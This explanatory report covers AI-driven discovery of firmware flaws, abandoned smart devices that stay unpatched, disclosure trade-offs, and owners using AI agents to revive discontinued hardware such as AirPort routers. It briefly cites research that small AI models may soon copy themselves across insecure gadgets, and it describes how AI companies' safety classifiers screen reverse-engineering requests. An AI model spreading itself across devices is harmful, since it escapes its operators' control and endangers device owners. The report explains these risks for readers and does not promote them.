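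In October 2026 Anthropic published research on a related danger. *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Barrett, 2026) reports that small AI models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across poorly secured gadgets. Not every device could host such a model. The C6N camera described earlier could be attacked, but its 64 MB of working memory is far too little to run a language model that could plan an attack.

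Failures could also expose the attack. If a worm ruined one device in twenty, people would complain and researchers would examine the broken devices. Detection is most useful when someone can act on it quickly. Kershaw (2026) describes how GitHub, which hosts much of the world's source code, took 73 Microsoft-related projects offline in a little over a minute after a worm had infected some of them. GitHub could do this because it controls the platform. Nobody can disconnect all the cameras and lamps in people's homes in the same way, although a manufacturer could block its own devices from its servers.

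Owners can limit the damage by putting household devices on a separate network, such as a router's guest network. If the router keeps the networks apart, an infected lamp can't contact the owner's laptop. This doesn't protect accessories plugged into the laptop, and it wouldn't have helped with the Romo, where the fault was on DJI's server.

No publicly documented malware reverse engineers unfamiliar devices by itself and spreads through them. Schlarp wouldn't be surprised if such malware already existed, but offers no evidence that it does. The proof of concept shows that an AI-driven worm can adapt to known kinds of computer. Changing the firmware of unfamiliar devices without supervision, and without breaking many of them, is considerably harder. Relying on that difficulty to last would be unwise, since the cost of the analysis has already fallen so far.

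### How many flaws attackers use

The number of flaws recorded for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, with VulnCheck counting 100,222, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). A different tracker recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to the use of AI to search for flaws. Yet the share of flaws that attackers were known to have exploited stayed near 1.4%.

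If the share had been 1.4% in both years, the number of exploited flaws would have doubled along with the total, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222.

The share fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). The company identified 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. If 1.9% held for all of 2025, the total for that year would be about 915, close to the 884 that VulnCheck added to its list. An increase from either figure to 1,400 would be more than half, which is serious but well short of doubling.

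Other counts also show exploitation growing more slowly than discovery. Hinton reports Cisco Talos figures in which published flaws rose 105% over a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 210, two-thirds more than 2025. The totals from all three organisations rose, but they can't be compared directly because the organisations use different definitions.

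The percentage of recorded flaws that attackers exploit is a poor measure of danger. Zero Day Clock does not calculate it, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. If they number thousands of minor flaws that would previously have gone unrecorded, the percentage falls even though nobody is safer. Lists of exploited flaws also omit some attacks. None of the flaws in medical records software that attackers used against VulnCheck's decoys had appeared on the US government's list by early December.

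Attackers don't seem to favor flaws found with AI so far. Of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck could attribute to AI tools in the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Among all flaws recorded in those six months, they had exploited 495, or 1.4%, which implies a total of about 35,000. The 1,061 are only about 3% of that total, a small and probably unrepresentative sample. If AI is behind most of the increase, most of the flaws it found have not been attributed to it.

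These figures also cover all kinds of software, from web programs to phones, and don't show how many of the exploited flaws were in firmware or how many people each flaw affected. One exploited flaw might have led to a single break-in or a million infected routers.

Greig reports that Google attributes the increase in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that were already public, rather than to a large number of secret ones. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn published fixes and announcements into exploits. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation begins within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). A laptop that updates itself within a few days may escape such an attack. A camera whose owner must install updates by hand is more likely to remain vulnerable,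 and one whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates may never be fixed.

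## Why flaws in old devices stay open

A researcher who finds a flaw in a camera usually can't fix the cameras in other people's homes. Someone has to correct the source code, build new firmware, sign it if the camera checks signatures, and get it onto each camera. Several companies may share this work, and if one of them does nothing, the owner gets no fix.

### The path of a fix

Forescout's 2020 study *AMNESIA:33*, by dos Santos, Dashevskyi and colleagues, traces the parts of a cheap smart plug. The plug connects to the network using uIP, a small open-source TCP/IP stack from 2001. The chip company MediaTek used uIP in a Wi-Fi module, and Broadlink built that module into a larger component that went into its plugs. A fix for uIP has to pass through the same companies in the same order before it reaches a plug in someone's home.

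A person who finds a flaw first needs someone to report it to. In one study, researchers found 33 new flaws in four open-source network stacks, and two coordination centres and GitHub's security team helped them contact the affected projects. Four projects issued official fixes, but the original versions of uIP, Contiki and PicoTCP had no fixes when the study was published. The researchers believed nobody still maintained these versions, though anyone could download them and build them into a new product.

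The component's developers may fix the flaw in the next version without telling anyone or requesting a CVE number, which is known as silent patching. A manufacturer using an older version then has no particular reason to replace it. SecurityWeek reports that this is a large part of why fixes for network components often don't reach people's devices. Forescout found that other people kept rediscovering silently patched flaws, though developers may hope that silence keeps attackers away.

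A manufacturer that does hear about the flaw has to work out which of its products contain the code, then rebuild and test the firmware for each one. This can take a long time. Schneider Electric confirmed that an earlier set of network flaws affected more than 60 of its product series, and it was still updating the list almost a year after the flaws became public.

Attackers take advantage of this delay. ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall’s Worst Bugs Aren’t Even Its Vendor’s Code* (2026) reports that the security company Eclypsium counted 373 security notices from 23 makers of network equipment and other infrastructure. Of the 38 notices that fixed flaws attackers were already using, 33 concerned bundled components from other developers. The notices cover five weeks and mostly business equipment, and some of the 33 may be different manufacturers' notices about the same flaw. In each case, customers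 had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild its firmware, while attackers could study the component's fix as soon as it appeared.

The last step is installing the update. Some devices do this automatically, but others need the owner to do it, and the owner may not know that an update exists. BGR's *The FBI Just Named 18 Popular Routers* notes that fixes may already have existed for some of the flaws that criminals used in a large router campaign. In those cases, installing the update was the only step left.

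### One component in many brands

Dos Santos and colleagues identified 158 companies that appeared to use the four flawed stacks. Of these, 36 made components for other companies and 122 sold finished devices. The products included smart plugs, cameras, printers, fire alarms and industrial controllers. The researchers estimated that millions of devices were vulnerable, and thought the true number was probably higher because many products don't outwardly show which stack they use.

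Manufacturers share components because writing network software is difficult and a tested stack already exists. In a 2019 industry survey that the researchers cite, 88% of projects for embedded devices reused existing code, and developers spent only 4% of design time on security and privacy assessments. A well-maintained shared stack is probably safer than one each plug manufacturer writes alone, but a mistake in it affects every product that uses it. A flaw in a network stack is also unusually exposed, because the stack processes every message that reaches the device, including messages that no application is waiting for.

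A manufacturer may not know that it ships a particular stack. It may have bought a finished Wi-Fi module without a full list of the software inside. Developers also copy parts of one project into another and rename them. The researchers found, for example, that an operating system from the chip designer Arm contained a copied part of the FNET stack, including one of its flaws. A manufacturer using that system might search its records for "FNET" and find nothing.

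Even knowing a device's operating system may not be enough to tell which network stack it uses. The Ezviz C6N camera runs RT-Thread, which the researchers list as a user of both uIP and lwIP, and they found no exploitable flaws in lwIP. Someone would have to examine the camera's firmware to find out which stack it uses, if either. AI agents can now do much of this work, so a manufacturer can check its old products more cheaply than it could in 2020.

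Sometimes the manufacturer knows about a flaw and still can't fix it. Dos Santos and colleagues describe a backup power supply whose network card came from a second company. The card ran a third company's operating system, which included a flawed stack from a fourth. After the third company went out of business, a corrected stack could not reach the power supply, even though the makers of the power supply and the card still existed.

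### What changes at the end of support

When support for a device ends, the manufacturer no longer looks for defects or fixes them, according to *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

Once a manufacturer stops fixing a device, any remaining flaw is permanent unless someone outside the company can repair it, and if the manufacturer has also stopped monitoring for flaws, the owner may never learn about it. When researchers publish a flaw in a shared software stack, the manufacturer may check only the products it still supports and list the affected ones. An owner whose old camera isn't on the list could easily conclude that it is safe, even though nobody has checked it.

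The end of support also disrupts coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw to the manufacturer first and publishes it once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. The delay gives the manufacturer time to protect its customers, and the deadline discourages it from ignoring the report. If the manufacturer has closed or won't make a fix, waiting 90 days, a common deadline, won't produce one.

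Publishing a report on the flaw then discloses it to owners and attackers at the same time. Owners can install an update if the product is supported. If it isn't, they have to find out that the report applies to their device and then change how they use it or stop using it, while attackers only have to read the report.

### Trail of Bits and two discontinued devices

In February 2025 the security company Trail of Bits took part in Junkyard, a contest for hacking products that their manufacturers no longer support. The company's *Exploiting zero days in abandoned hardware* describes how its team, working from the local network, gained full control of a Netgear WGR614v9 home router and the first Bitdefender Box, a security device that checks a home's internet traffic for threats. Bitdefender discontinued the Box in July 2021.

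The router's software had familiar kinds of flaws: a way around the login, mistakes in handling memory, and a place where it ran text from outside as a command. The team found them in a service that helps devices on a home network discover and configure each other. The team notes that other manufacturers' products have had similar problems with this service.

The Bitdefender Box checked the signature on new firmware, but it had no rollback protection and didn't ask for a login. Someone on the network could therefore reinstall an old version and use a flaw that Bitdefender had already fixed.

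The team also tried to download the newest firmware for the box, but the update servers were offline. They eventually found what they think is the last version elsewhere. An owner who had stored the box for a few years would have had the same trouble getting the final fixes, and most owners would have given up sooner.

Two devices can't show how common such flaws are, especially as the team chose ones that seemed likely to have interesting flaws "without needing months of reverse engineering". But this choice also shows that the months of work needed used to protect less convenient products. If an AI agent can do that work in hours, an attacker has less reason to avoid a device because its firmware is obscure. Trail of Bits doesn't mention using AI.

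The company published its full exploits along with the explanation. It advises owners to check whether their devices are still supported, and buyers to look up how long a manufacturer promises support. It suggests open-source firmware as one alternative to throwing old hardware away.

### Attacks on unsupported routers

In *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers*, published on 7 May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were infecting unsupported routers with a new variant of TheMoon, malware that researchers discovered in 2014. Some of the infected routers had remote administration turned on, which lets someone change the settings from outside the home. TheMoon doesn't need a password to infect a router, and it can make an infected router search for others to infect.

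Criminals use these routers as proxies, which pass on other people's internet traffic. Someone who steals cryptocurrency through a proxy appears to be connecting from the router owner's home. The owner may notice only that the router runs hot or the connection is unreliable, but many old routers have these problems without being hacked.

The FBI says routers from 2010 or earlier probably no longer receive updates. But age is only a rough guide. For example, the Bitdefender Box dates from around 2017 and lost support about four years later.

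On 12 March 2026 the agency published a second warning, *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* (2026), which describes infected routers and other connected devices in about 163 countries. According to ThreatBeat, the FBI believes that the proxy service SocksEscort had compromised and sold access to a total of about 369,000 devices since 2020. Far fewer were infected at any one time. 3DTested gives a US Justice Department figure of about 8,000 routers in February 2026, 2,500 of them in the United States. US and European authorities have since taken down the network.

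CISA warns in its fact sheet of 5 February 2026 that state-backed attackers also use unsupported routers, firewalls and similar equipment to enter networks and stay there. A CISA directive requires US civilian agencies to replace such equipment within 12 to 18 months, according to *CISA pushes Federal agencies to retire end-of-support edge devices* (Paganini, 2026). The deadline suggests how long replacement takes even for organisations with budgets and technical staff.

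Missing support is only one reason routers are easy targets. In July 2026, agencies from 12 countries warned that Russian state hackers were getting into routers through weak credentials for SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, as Maundrill (2026) reports in *Russian State Hackers Target Vulnerable Routers Worldwide*. Even a new, fully updated router can have weak credentials. The FBI's March 2026 warning also covers devices for which fixes may have existed. These campaigns are good evidence that attackers look for routers that are easy to break into, but they don't show what share of the victims had unsupported devices.

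AI is not known to have been used in any of these attacks. Neither the FBI's 2025 warning nor the CISA fact sheet mentions it, and TheMoon and SocksEscort were active years before AI agents could analyse firmware. The attackers used known flaws and poor passwords. If AI makes analysis easier, attackers could also target models that nobody has bothered to study, but for now they seem to find enough victims among the familiar ones.

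### More flaws to fix

AI has increased the number of flaws that need fixing. Device manufacturers use many open-source projects, so a backlog of fixes waiting for volunteers to review them also delays fixes for devices. AI can also help write and test fixes, which may shorten that wait, but manufacturers may still not rebuild the firmware of products they no longer sell.

The new flaws from Forescout's November 2026 study are at the start of this path. When the study came out, manufacturers other than Siemens were still investigating whether their products were affected, according to Pogorelec. Some of the affected devices are discontinued and have no manufacturer left to fix them.

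### Whether to publish a flaw that nobody will fix

Forescout had already faced this problem in 2020. It published the flaws in the abandoned stacks, with a description and severity rating for each, even though some versions had no official fix. It gave its list of affected manufacturers to government agencies and coordination centres instead of publishing it, and relied on them and the manufacturers to issue warnings. It also withheld the names of the companies behind the backup power supply because of what the equipment was used for.

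This compromise made attackers' work harder, since they had to find out for themselves which products contained a flawed stack, but owners had to do the same. A manufacturer that has gone out of business won't issue a warning, so owners of its products might never learn that their device has the published flaw.

Suppose 100,000 old cameras share a flaw, and publishing it would lead 10,000 owners to unplug theirs. The other 90,000 cameras would be exposed to anyone who read about the flaw. If no attacker would otherwise have found it, publication does more harm than good. If attackers would have found it within a few months, those 90,000 cameras would have been exposed anyway, and publication leaves 10,000 owners better off.

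The case for publishing therefore depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find the flaw. Forescout's experience with silent patches suggests that people often rediscover flaws in widely used components, and Google and Anthropic independently found the same 18-year-old flaw in server firmware. As AI makes flaws easier to find, secrecy will probably protect old devices for less time. Publishing also helps people who can act on the flaw, such as volunteers who maintain replacement firmware and companies that write firewall rules to block attacks.

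The argument against publishing is that many owners will never see the warning. People who still use a 15-year-old router probably don't read security blogs. Attackers do read them, and Google's researchers suspect that some already use AI to turn announcements into exploits. A rare product may also have been safe mainly because nobody thought to look at it, and a published report removes that protection.

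Delaying publication of a flaw makes sense if someone can use the time. When a flaw in an abandoned stack also affects supported products, their manufacturers need time to prepare fixes. A volunteer project might need a few weeks to protect the devices it covers. But if nobody is working on a fix or contacting owners, the delay only leaves owners uninformed for longer.

Keeping a flaw secret permanently is easiest to defend for specialised equipment with few users, where whoever found the flaw or a government agency can warn each user privately. It is much harder to defend for common home routers, because attackers already study them and nobody has a list of their owners.

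A researcher can also publish a notice with the product's name, the class of flaw and advice for owners, but withhold the working exploit. Trail of Bits released everything, which lets other researchers check and learn from the work but also saves attackers the effort of repeating it. Withholding the exploit delays attackers less than it used to, because an AI agent can use the product's name and the class of flaw to narrow its search. It still seems the better default for a device that many people use and nobody will fix, since owners need to know that the device is unsafe but have no use for an exploit.

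### What an owner can do

The first step is to check on the manufacturer's website whether the model still gets security updates. If support has ended, CISA advises installing the last available version until the device can be replaced. That version fixes the flaws the manufacturer knew about in time to patch, but it has to be installed while the download is still available.

Disconnecting the device from the network is the surest protection against remote attacks. It works well for a printer that also has a USB port, or an oven that still heats without its app. But a camera that sends its video through the manufacturer's server may become useless.

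If the device needs a connection, the owner can isolate it on a guest network. In *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, Lee (2026) expects AI to keep finding flaws that are difficult or impossible to patch, and recommends that organisations use isolation, close monitoring, and firewalls that recognise and block attacks. Lee works at Cisco Talos, and Cisco benefits from this advice because it sells firewalls, but the advice is sound for a hospital or factory that can't replace a machine quickly. Few households have such a firewall. Isolation also leaves the flaw in place, so an attacker who reaches an isolated camera can still watch through it.

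None of this helps much with an old router, because the router itself connects the home to the internet and keeps the other devices apart. The FBI recommends replacing unsupported routers. Owners who can't do so yet can remove some of the easiest ways in by turning off remote administration and setting a strong password.

Restarting the router is less reliable. The FBI's 2025 advice includes a restart, but Russian military intelligence later took over home and office routers in a campaign. An FBI official then said restarting would not solve the problem, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *FBI offers urgent guidance on securing home routers*. Guidance that the NSA recommends describes this campaign as DNS hijacking, in which attackers make a router look up web addresses through a server they control. A router normally keeps its settings when it restarts, so a malicious DNS setting would probably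 survive.

Replacing an old device costs money and turns working hardware into waste, and the new device will eventually lose support too. Buyers can at least compare how long manufacturers promise to provide updates, which some laws now require them to state.

Community firmware such as OpenWrt can keep a router in use with current software, and it is the only one of these options that may remove the flaw. But volunteers have to support the model and keep releasing updates, the device has to accept software that the manufacturer didn't sign, and the owner has to keep installing the updates. Most cameras, vacuum cleaners and other household devices have no such firmware, though AI agents have started to make writing it practical.

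## Using AI to restore abandoned devices

A device can also become useless even though its hardware and firmware still work. Many products depend on a server, a phone app or the manufacturer's approval, and the manufacturer can withdraw any of them. Owners have begun using AI agents to help replace whatever was withdrawn.

### Working hardware without its service

In *You Bought It They Bricked It*, Jack Tigar Humphries gives several examples of abandoned devices. Spotify discontinued Car Thing, a $90 dashboard screen for playing its music, five months after launch. It disabled every unit in December 2024 and told owners to recycle them. Revolv made a $299 hub for controlling smart-home products. Google's Nest bought the company and then shut down the server the hubs needed, so they all stopped working. When Belkin ended the servers and app for its Wemo products, they lost app control, remote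 access and voice assistant support, but a smart plug in that state may still work as an ordinary plug.

Apple's AirPort routers are losing their usefulness more slowly. Apple has retired them, and although they still carry internet traffic, owners can change the settings only with Apple's AirPort Utility program. In the release notes for a June 2026 test version of iOS 27, Apple announced that the iPhone version would become unavailable to anyone who had not already downloaded it (Sellers, 2026, *Apple will remove the AirPort Utility app from the App Store soon*). Someone who later buys a new phone and a new computer could be unable to change the password on a router that still works.

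Owners can lose control even while the service is running. In *Reverse Engineering My Coway Air Purifier to Ditch the Cloud*, Goldman (2026) describes wanting a single button to switch off the lights and turn up the fan of an air purifier, which also provided white noise at night. Remote commands had to go through Coway's servers, so Goldman used the home automation program Home Assistant with an add-on that imitates Coway's phone app.

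The add-on broke at least once or twice a year. Coway blocked it for sending too many requests and allowed it again only after a long argument with users. When the company rewrote its app, someone had to rewrite the add-on. Small changes to a web page also broke it, and at other times the servers were down. Coway once banned Goldman's account for running an old version of the add-on, and Goldman couldn't control the fan remotely for weeks.

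Household appliances often last longer than their software support. Samsung says it supports its connected appliances for up to seven years, with exceptions (Garland, 2026, *How Long Do Samsung Smart Appliances Get Software Support?*). The terms can change even within that period. In July 2026, Samsung ended free access to the interface that outside programs use to connect to its SmartThings service (Posch, 2026, *Samsung’s SmartThings API Terminates Free Access*).

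### The AirPort project

Humphries set out to replace AirPort Utility without changing the routers' firmware. New firmware would have been harder to make. Many devices accept only signed firmware, and even an unlocked device may need drivers that only the manufacturer has. Replacing the management program avoids both problems, because the router keeps running Apple's software and receives the same kinds of message as before.

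Humphries first asked OpenAI's Codex, using the model GPT-5.5, to reconstruct the source code of AirPort Utility from its machine code, but this went badly. Even a simple button was entangled with large amounts of Apple's graphics code that had nothing to do with routers. The reconstructed pieces were also hard to check for correctness, because they were difficult to connect to anything a router did.

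Humphries then treated the running program as the specification, working through its menus by hand while recording the screen, a description of each visible control, and the messages between the computer and the router. The recordings all had timestamps, so Codex could match each click with the messages that followed. The messages were encrypted, so Codex had to examine parts of the program's code to read them, but the recordings were enough for everything else.

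Codex wrote a new program and operated it automatically, repeating each recorded task from a known router configuration. A separate program compared the messages that the new program and Apple's exchanged with the router. It ignored differences that shouldn't matter, such as timestamps, but required the same settings and values. When the messages didn't match, Codex revised its work and tried again, often several times before Humphries looked at the changes.

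| Part of the project | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Router models | 6 |
| Firmware versions | 4 |
| Kinds of operation recorded | 184 |
| Settings covered | 144 |
| Screenshots and descriptions of the screen | 2,700 |
| Network packets recorded | 57,000 |
| Repetitions of recorded tasks | 870 |
| Automated tests | 650 |
| Lines of code, including tests | 50,000 |

The new program can find and set up a router, change the same settings as Apple's program, manage attached disks and install firmware signed by Apple. In tests on real routers, Humphries confirmed that changed settings took effect and that restarts, resets, firmware installation and disk erasure worked.

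Humphries estimates that repeating the project with the same method would take a person four to five days, instead of the months that manual reverse engineering would need. The estimate is plausible, but it doesn't include the time Humphries spent finding a method that worked. Nobody did the same job by hand for comparison, so the figure of months is only an expectation. Codex also had some help from earlier published work on the older version of Apple's protocol. Besides human time, the project used billions of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge.

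A second project suggests that the method works on other hardware. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to reverse engineer hardware*, Schaller (2026) describes buying a film scanner that was supposed to work with Linux but didn't, because the manufacturer had changed the chip inside and kept the product's name. After a long time without progress, Schaller gave up for a few months. Schaller later succeeded by letting Claude operate the manufacturer's Windows driver (the program that lets a computer use the scanner) and record the messages it sent. Claude could then compare these with the messages from a new Linux driver and treat each difference as a possible mistake. Schaller had the first recognisable scan within hours and a nearly perfect driver some days later.

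### One write or three

The most instructive failure of the AirPort project came during the setup of a Time Capsule, an AirPort router with a built-in disk. Apple's program sent a group of settings in a single write (one instruction to store them). The replacement program sent the same settings and values in three writes. Codex treated the two versions as equivalent, but the router rejected the three writes.

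Humphries suggests that the router may require certain settings to be written together, or that a complete group may trigger an internal change that the messages don't show. For example, if a network name, a password and an encryption type were written separately, the router would have a new name but no password yet after the first write, and its firmware might not continue from there. Apple's programmers would have known about such a rule, but it doesn't appear in a recording of successful setups.

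Codex changed the replacement to send one write and changed the comparison program to also check how settings were grouped. The comparison program had contained a wrong assumption about which differences matter. Any number of tests based on that assumption could have passed without revealing the mistake, which showed up only on the real router.

A replacement can also match every recording and still fail in a situation that nobody recorded. The version that matched the Time Capsule recordings didn't work with an older AirPort Express, which uses an earlier protocol and has music-streaming settings that the Time Capsule lacks. Humphries bought four more routers and made new recordings, but tried only a small fraction of the possible network settings. Humphries also had no way to test PPPoE, a login method that some internet providers use, so an owner with such a provider would be the first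 to find out whether the replacement works.

The paper also gives the example of a camera. If an agent repeats the request that starts a video stream and the picture appears, this shows that the request works, but not when the camera allows streaming or what happens if another phone is already watching. Sending the same request fifty more times would add almost nothing, but sending it once with a second phone connected might disprove the agent's explanation.

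Some useful tests, such as erasing the disk of a router that holds a family's photos, are too destructive to run freely. An imitation router built from recordings can give the right replies, but it may not reproduce the internal changes that make such an operation dangerous. The 650 tests are therefore good evidence that the replacement handles ordinary tasks on the six models, but much weaker evidence that it handles unusual settings or other models.

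### Missing knowledge and missing authority

AirPort routers would accept commands from any program that logged in correctly and sent the right messages, but Apple had never published those messages, so owners did not know what to send. An AI agent can recover this kind of knowledge. Humphries distinguishes it from authority, such as a secret key or a server's approval, which the manufacturer can withhold even from someone who fully understands the device.

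Suppose a camera won't start without a response from the manufacturer's server, and the manufacturer shuts the server down. An AI agent could study the firmware and recordings of old network traffic to work out what the response contained. A small program on the owner's computer can then replace the server, provided the camera doesn't require a response signed with the manufacturer's private key. If it does, knowing the contents isn't enough, because the owner can't produce the signature without the key.

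Goldman put off replacing Coway's servers for years because of this problem. Goldman assumed that the purifier checks a server's certificate, a signed document showing that the server belongs to Coway, and would refuse to connect to a home-made server. A language model can now do much of the tedious preparation for such a project, unattended and in minutes according to Goldman, but that work doesn't provide a valid certificate.

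The approach also depended on Coway's servers. The Home Assistant add-on could already communicate with them, but Coway could still block the add-on or ban the people who used it.

The AirPort project has a similar limit. The replacement program can install firmware that Apple has signed, but Apple has retired the routers and is unlikely to sign fixes for newly discovered flaws. Owners regain control of their settings, but any flaws in the firmware remain, so the FBI's advice to replace unsupported routers still applies.

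A security flaw can sometimes substitute for authority over a device, as it did with Schlarp's lamp. But relying on flaws is a poor way to restore a product that thousands of people own, because some devices won't have a usable flaw, and attackers can also use any flaw until it is fixed.

Keys are not the only obstacle. Car Thing played music from Spotify, and reverse engineering the device doesn't give its owner the right to stream Spotify's catalogue. Humphries accepts that some products depend on licensed content or on computing that can't be done on the device. When a device could work locally, its manufacturer already has the knowledge and authority to make that possible, and Humphries wants it to hand over control when support ends.

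AirPort was also a favourable case because the routers never needed Apple's servers for ordinary use and the original program still ran. Once Nest had shut down Revolv's server, nobody could record its service. It helps to record a service before it closes if the aim is to replace it.

### Washing machines, televisions and mirrors

Some owners who altered their devices with AI in autumn 2026 named the model and explained what they changed, but many projects are known only from a short post and a picture.

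*Máquina da Samsung ficou “burra”, mas usuário conserta seu cérebro com IA* (Bertonzin, 2026) describes an owner who restored internet control to a 2014 Samsung washing machine after Samsung had stopped supporting it. The owner used Claude to write software that connected the machine to Samsung's current SmartThings app, and reported on Reddit that the job took about two hours. The evidence is the owner's own account, though it names the exact model. The machine still depends on a Samsung service, and Samsung could cut it off again.

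Most of the altered televisions weren't abandoned, but their owners were tired of advertising, slow menus and tracking. Сизов (2026) explains in *Люди використовують штучний інтелект, щоб знову зробити свої розумні телевізори дурними* that modern sets identify what is on the screen from screenshots or sound, and that companies sell this information or use it to target advertisements.

송 (2026), in *클로드 코드로 TCL 구글TV 앱 25개를 껐더니 메모리 192MB가 83MB로 줄었다*, reports that the developer Mihir Gupta used Claude Code on a slow TCL television to disable 25 preinstalled apps and replace the home screen with a simpler one. The home screen's memory use fell from 192 MB to 83 MB, though this was measured on only one television.

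Such changes are smaller than the posts sometimes suggest. Koebler writes of people replacing their televisions' operating systems, but Gupta's television kept its own. Tom's Hardware's *Developer uses Claude Code to debloat Android smart TV* describes an agent that switched off apps and shortened animations without root access (full administrator control). An owner can usually undo changes like these, whereas a failed firmware replacement may leave the device unable to start.

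Several developers have published tools so that others can repeat their work. Mehta (2026), in *Fed up with ads and bloatware on your smart TV?*, found large differences in how well the developers had tested these tools. TV Detox is supposed to work on sets running Android 9 to 14, but its developer had tried the changes only on emulated televisions. The developer of Clean Your TV claims to have tested it on more than 80 models from over two dozen brands. That project came out of the viral post, described earlier, about a parents' television.

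The post had more than 6.2 million views by 21 October, and a similar project called dumbtv had 420 stars on GitHub (송, 2026, *스마트TV 광고 떼는 클로드 코드 열풍…조회 620만 속 벽돌 된 TV도 나왔다*). Like REA's star count, these figures are a better measure of attention than of use.

The evidence for exercise mirrors and picture frames is weaker still. Koebler saw posts on X from people who had revived Lululemon's exercise mirrors, which have a built-in screen for workout classes, and turned picture frames into smart calendars. iMagazine's *AI ożywia elektrośmieci, ale ma to swoją cenę* (2026) describes owners using agents to get a mirror's screen running again as a simple display. This keeps expensive hardware from being thrown away but doesn't bring back the classes.

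It is also unclear how much of this is due to AI. Koebler points out that volunteers had already spent hundreds of hours reviving abandoned devices by hand, and some had published their work on these mirrors. An agent that finds such a project has much less to work out. People are probably more likely to post successes than failures, so the posts can't show how often attempts succeed.

### Benefits and new risks

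Using AI to restore an abandoned device saves its owner the price of a new one and keeps usable hardware from being thrown away. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, was unsure about the trend at first but came to see it as one of the few uses of language models worth getting excited about. The risks depend heavily on what the device was worth before the work began.

A failed attempt to change a device's software does more harm to a new television than to an exercise mirror that has already stopped working. Mehta cites one person who ruined a television and another who got stuck partway through changing an Amazon Fire TV device, and warns that altering the software voids the warranty. Samsung and LG televisions don't run Android, which makes changes harder, and forcing changes on a Samsung set can ruin it. Paul (2026), in *Why letting Claude clean your TV's bloatware isn't the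 best idea*, had already warned in September that an agent could crash a television. Nobody has counted the attempts, so the failure rate is unknown.

Manufacturers' own updates can fail too. TechRadar's *'I'll have to throw away all the holiday food I bought'* reports that a Samsung update stopped some refrigerators in South Korea from cooling. Those owners could ask Samsung for help, but someone whose television fails after they use an AI agent to modify its firmware may have nobody to ask.

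A device that appears to work may still be unsafe. iMagazine warns that people who can't read code are installing software that may contain memory flaws or let anyone on the network connect without a password. The article doesn't identify a revived device with such a flaw, but the AirPort project shows how one could arise. Some of its experiments made routers broadcast poorly secured Wi-Fi networks, which an owner who was only checking whether the new program worked might not have noticed. Humphries concluded that an isolated test network would have been safer.

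Replacing only the control program is usually safer than replacing the firmware, because the device keeps its original software and the owner can delete the new program. Even so, Codex left some routers in states that Humphries had to fix with a physical reset.

Owners who alter supported devices may also lose updates. Сизов reports that the developer of dumbtv promises a television without updates that the owner didn't ask for. Some updates add advertisements, but others fix security flaws, and blocking all of them leaves those flaws unfixed. An abandoned device will get no more updates anyway, so the case for altering it is stronger.

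Simpler options may be enough for a television. In *People are using AI to ‘dumb down’ their smart TVs*, Maimann (2026) reports that critics say there are easier and safer ways to declutter one. People could already install alternative home screens and tools for removing unwanted apps before they used AI agents for this, and those options have at least been tried on other people's televisions.

Replacement software also needs maintenance. Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, told Koebler that recreating software has become easy but maintaining it is still a lot of work. Mehta thinks many developers of the television tools will soon stop supporting them. The Coway add-on, for example, could break each time the company changes its app or web pages.

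Adding support for a device to an established project helps keep that support maintained. By the time Schaller finished the scanner driver, someone else had already added support for the scanner to SANE, the standard Linux scanning software. Schaller had duplicated much of the work, but other owners now have a version in a project that doesn't depend on one person's interest. OpenWrt offers router owners the same advantage. Most one-evening projects aren't part of a larger project like these, and publishing the code doesn't by itself attract other maintainers.

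iMagazine recommends using revived devices only offline and away from sensitive data. This is good advice for a mirror that has become a picture display, and especially for a baby monitor with AI-written firmware, which combines a camera with code that nobody has reviewed. It would defeat the purpose of reconnecting a washing machine, and a router can't do its job offline. A guest network is a reasonable compromise for the washing machine, as long as the software can still reach it.

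An owner can also ask an agent to repair the software when something breaks, which may partly make up for the lack of a maintainer. But the owner would need continued access to a capable agent, and by November AI companies had restricted the accounts of some people who used their models for this kind of work.

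## How AI companies restrict reverse engineering

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially bans reverse engineering, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*. But both companies automatically check for requests that could help someone break into computer systems, and a request to analyse firmware often looks like one.

### The same request from an owner, a researcher or an attacker

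An owner, a researcher and an attacker can all download the same firmware for a cheap camera, give it to an agent, and ask in the same words whether anyone can log in without the password. The owner might have lost the password to an abandoned camera, the researcher might want to report the flaw to the manufacturer, and the attacker might want to watch strangers.

AI companies screen requests to reverse engineer firmware with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as ordinary programming or a possible cyberattack. A classifier can analyze the request and the firmware, but neither shows who owns the device. *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, by jakubfras, notes that a request to find vulnerabilities in an application could likewise come from its owner or from someone preparing to attack it.

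Someone who asks an agent to try the same attack on hundreds of internet addresses is probably not just repairing their own camera. But most reverse engineering happens before any attack, and at that stage an attacker's session can look just like an owner's. OpenAI's 2025 *Codex system card* warns that measures against malware could also impede legitimate programming that uses similar techniques.

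Proof of ownership wouldn't remove every reason to refuse. An exploit that an honest owner develops for one camera may work on every camera of that model, and the owner may publish it. In *The PurrTol*, amemefarmer describes trying to turn an abandoned Facebook Portal, a display for video calls, into a cat toy. By the owner's account, Claude helped for 18 days and then refused to continue. The purpose was harmless, but a method of bypassing the display's locks might also have worked on other people's Portals.

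### Anthropic's switch to an older model

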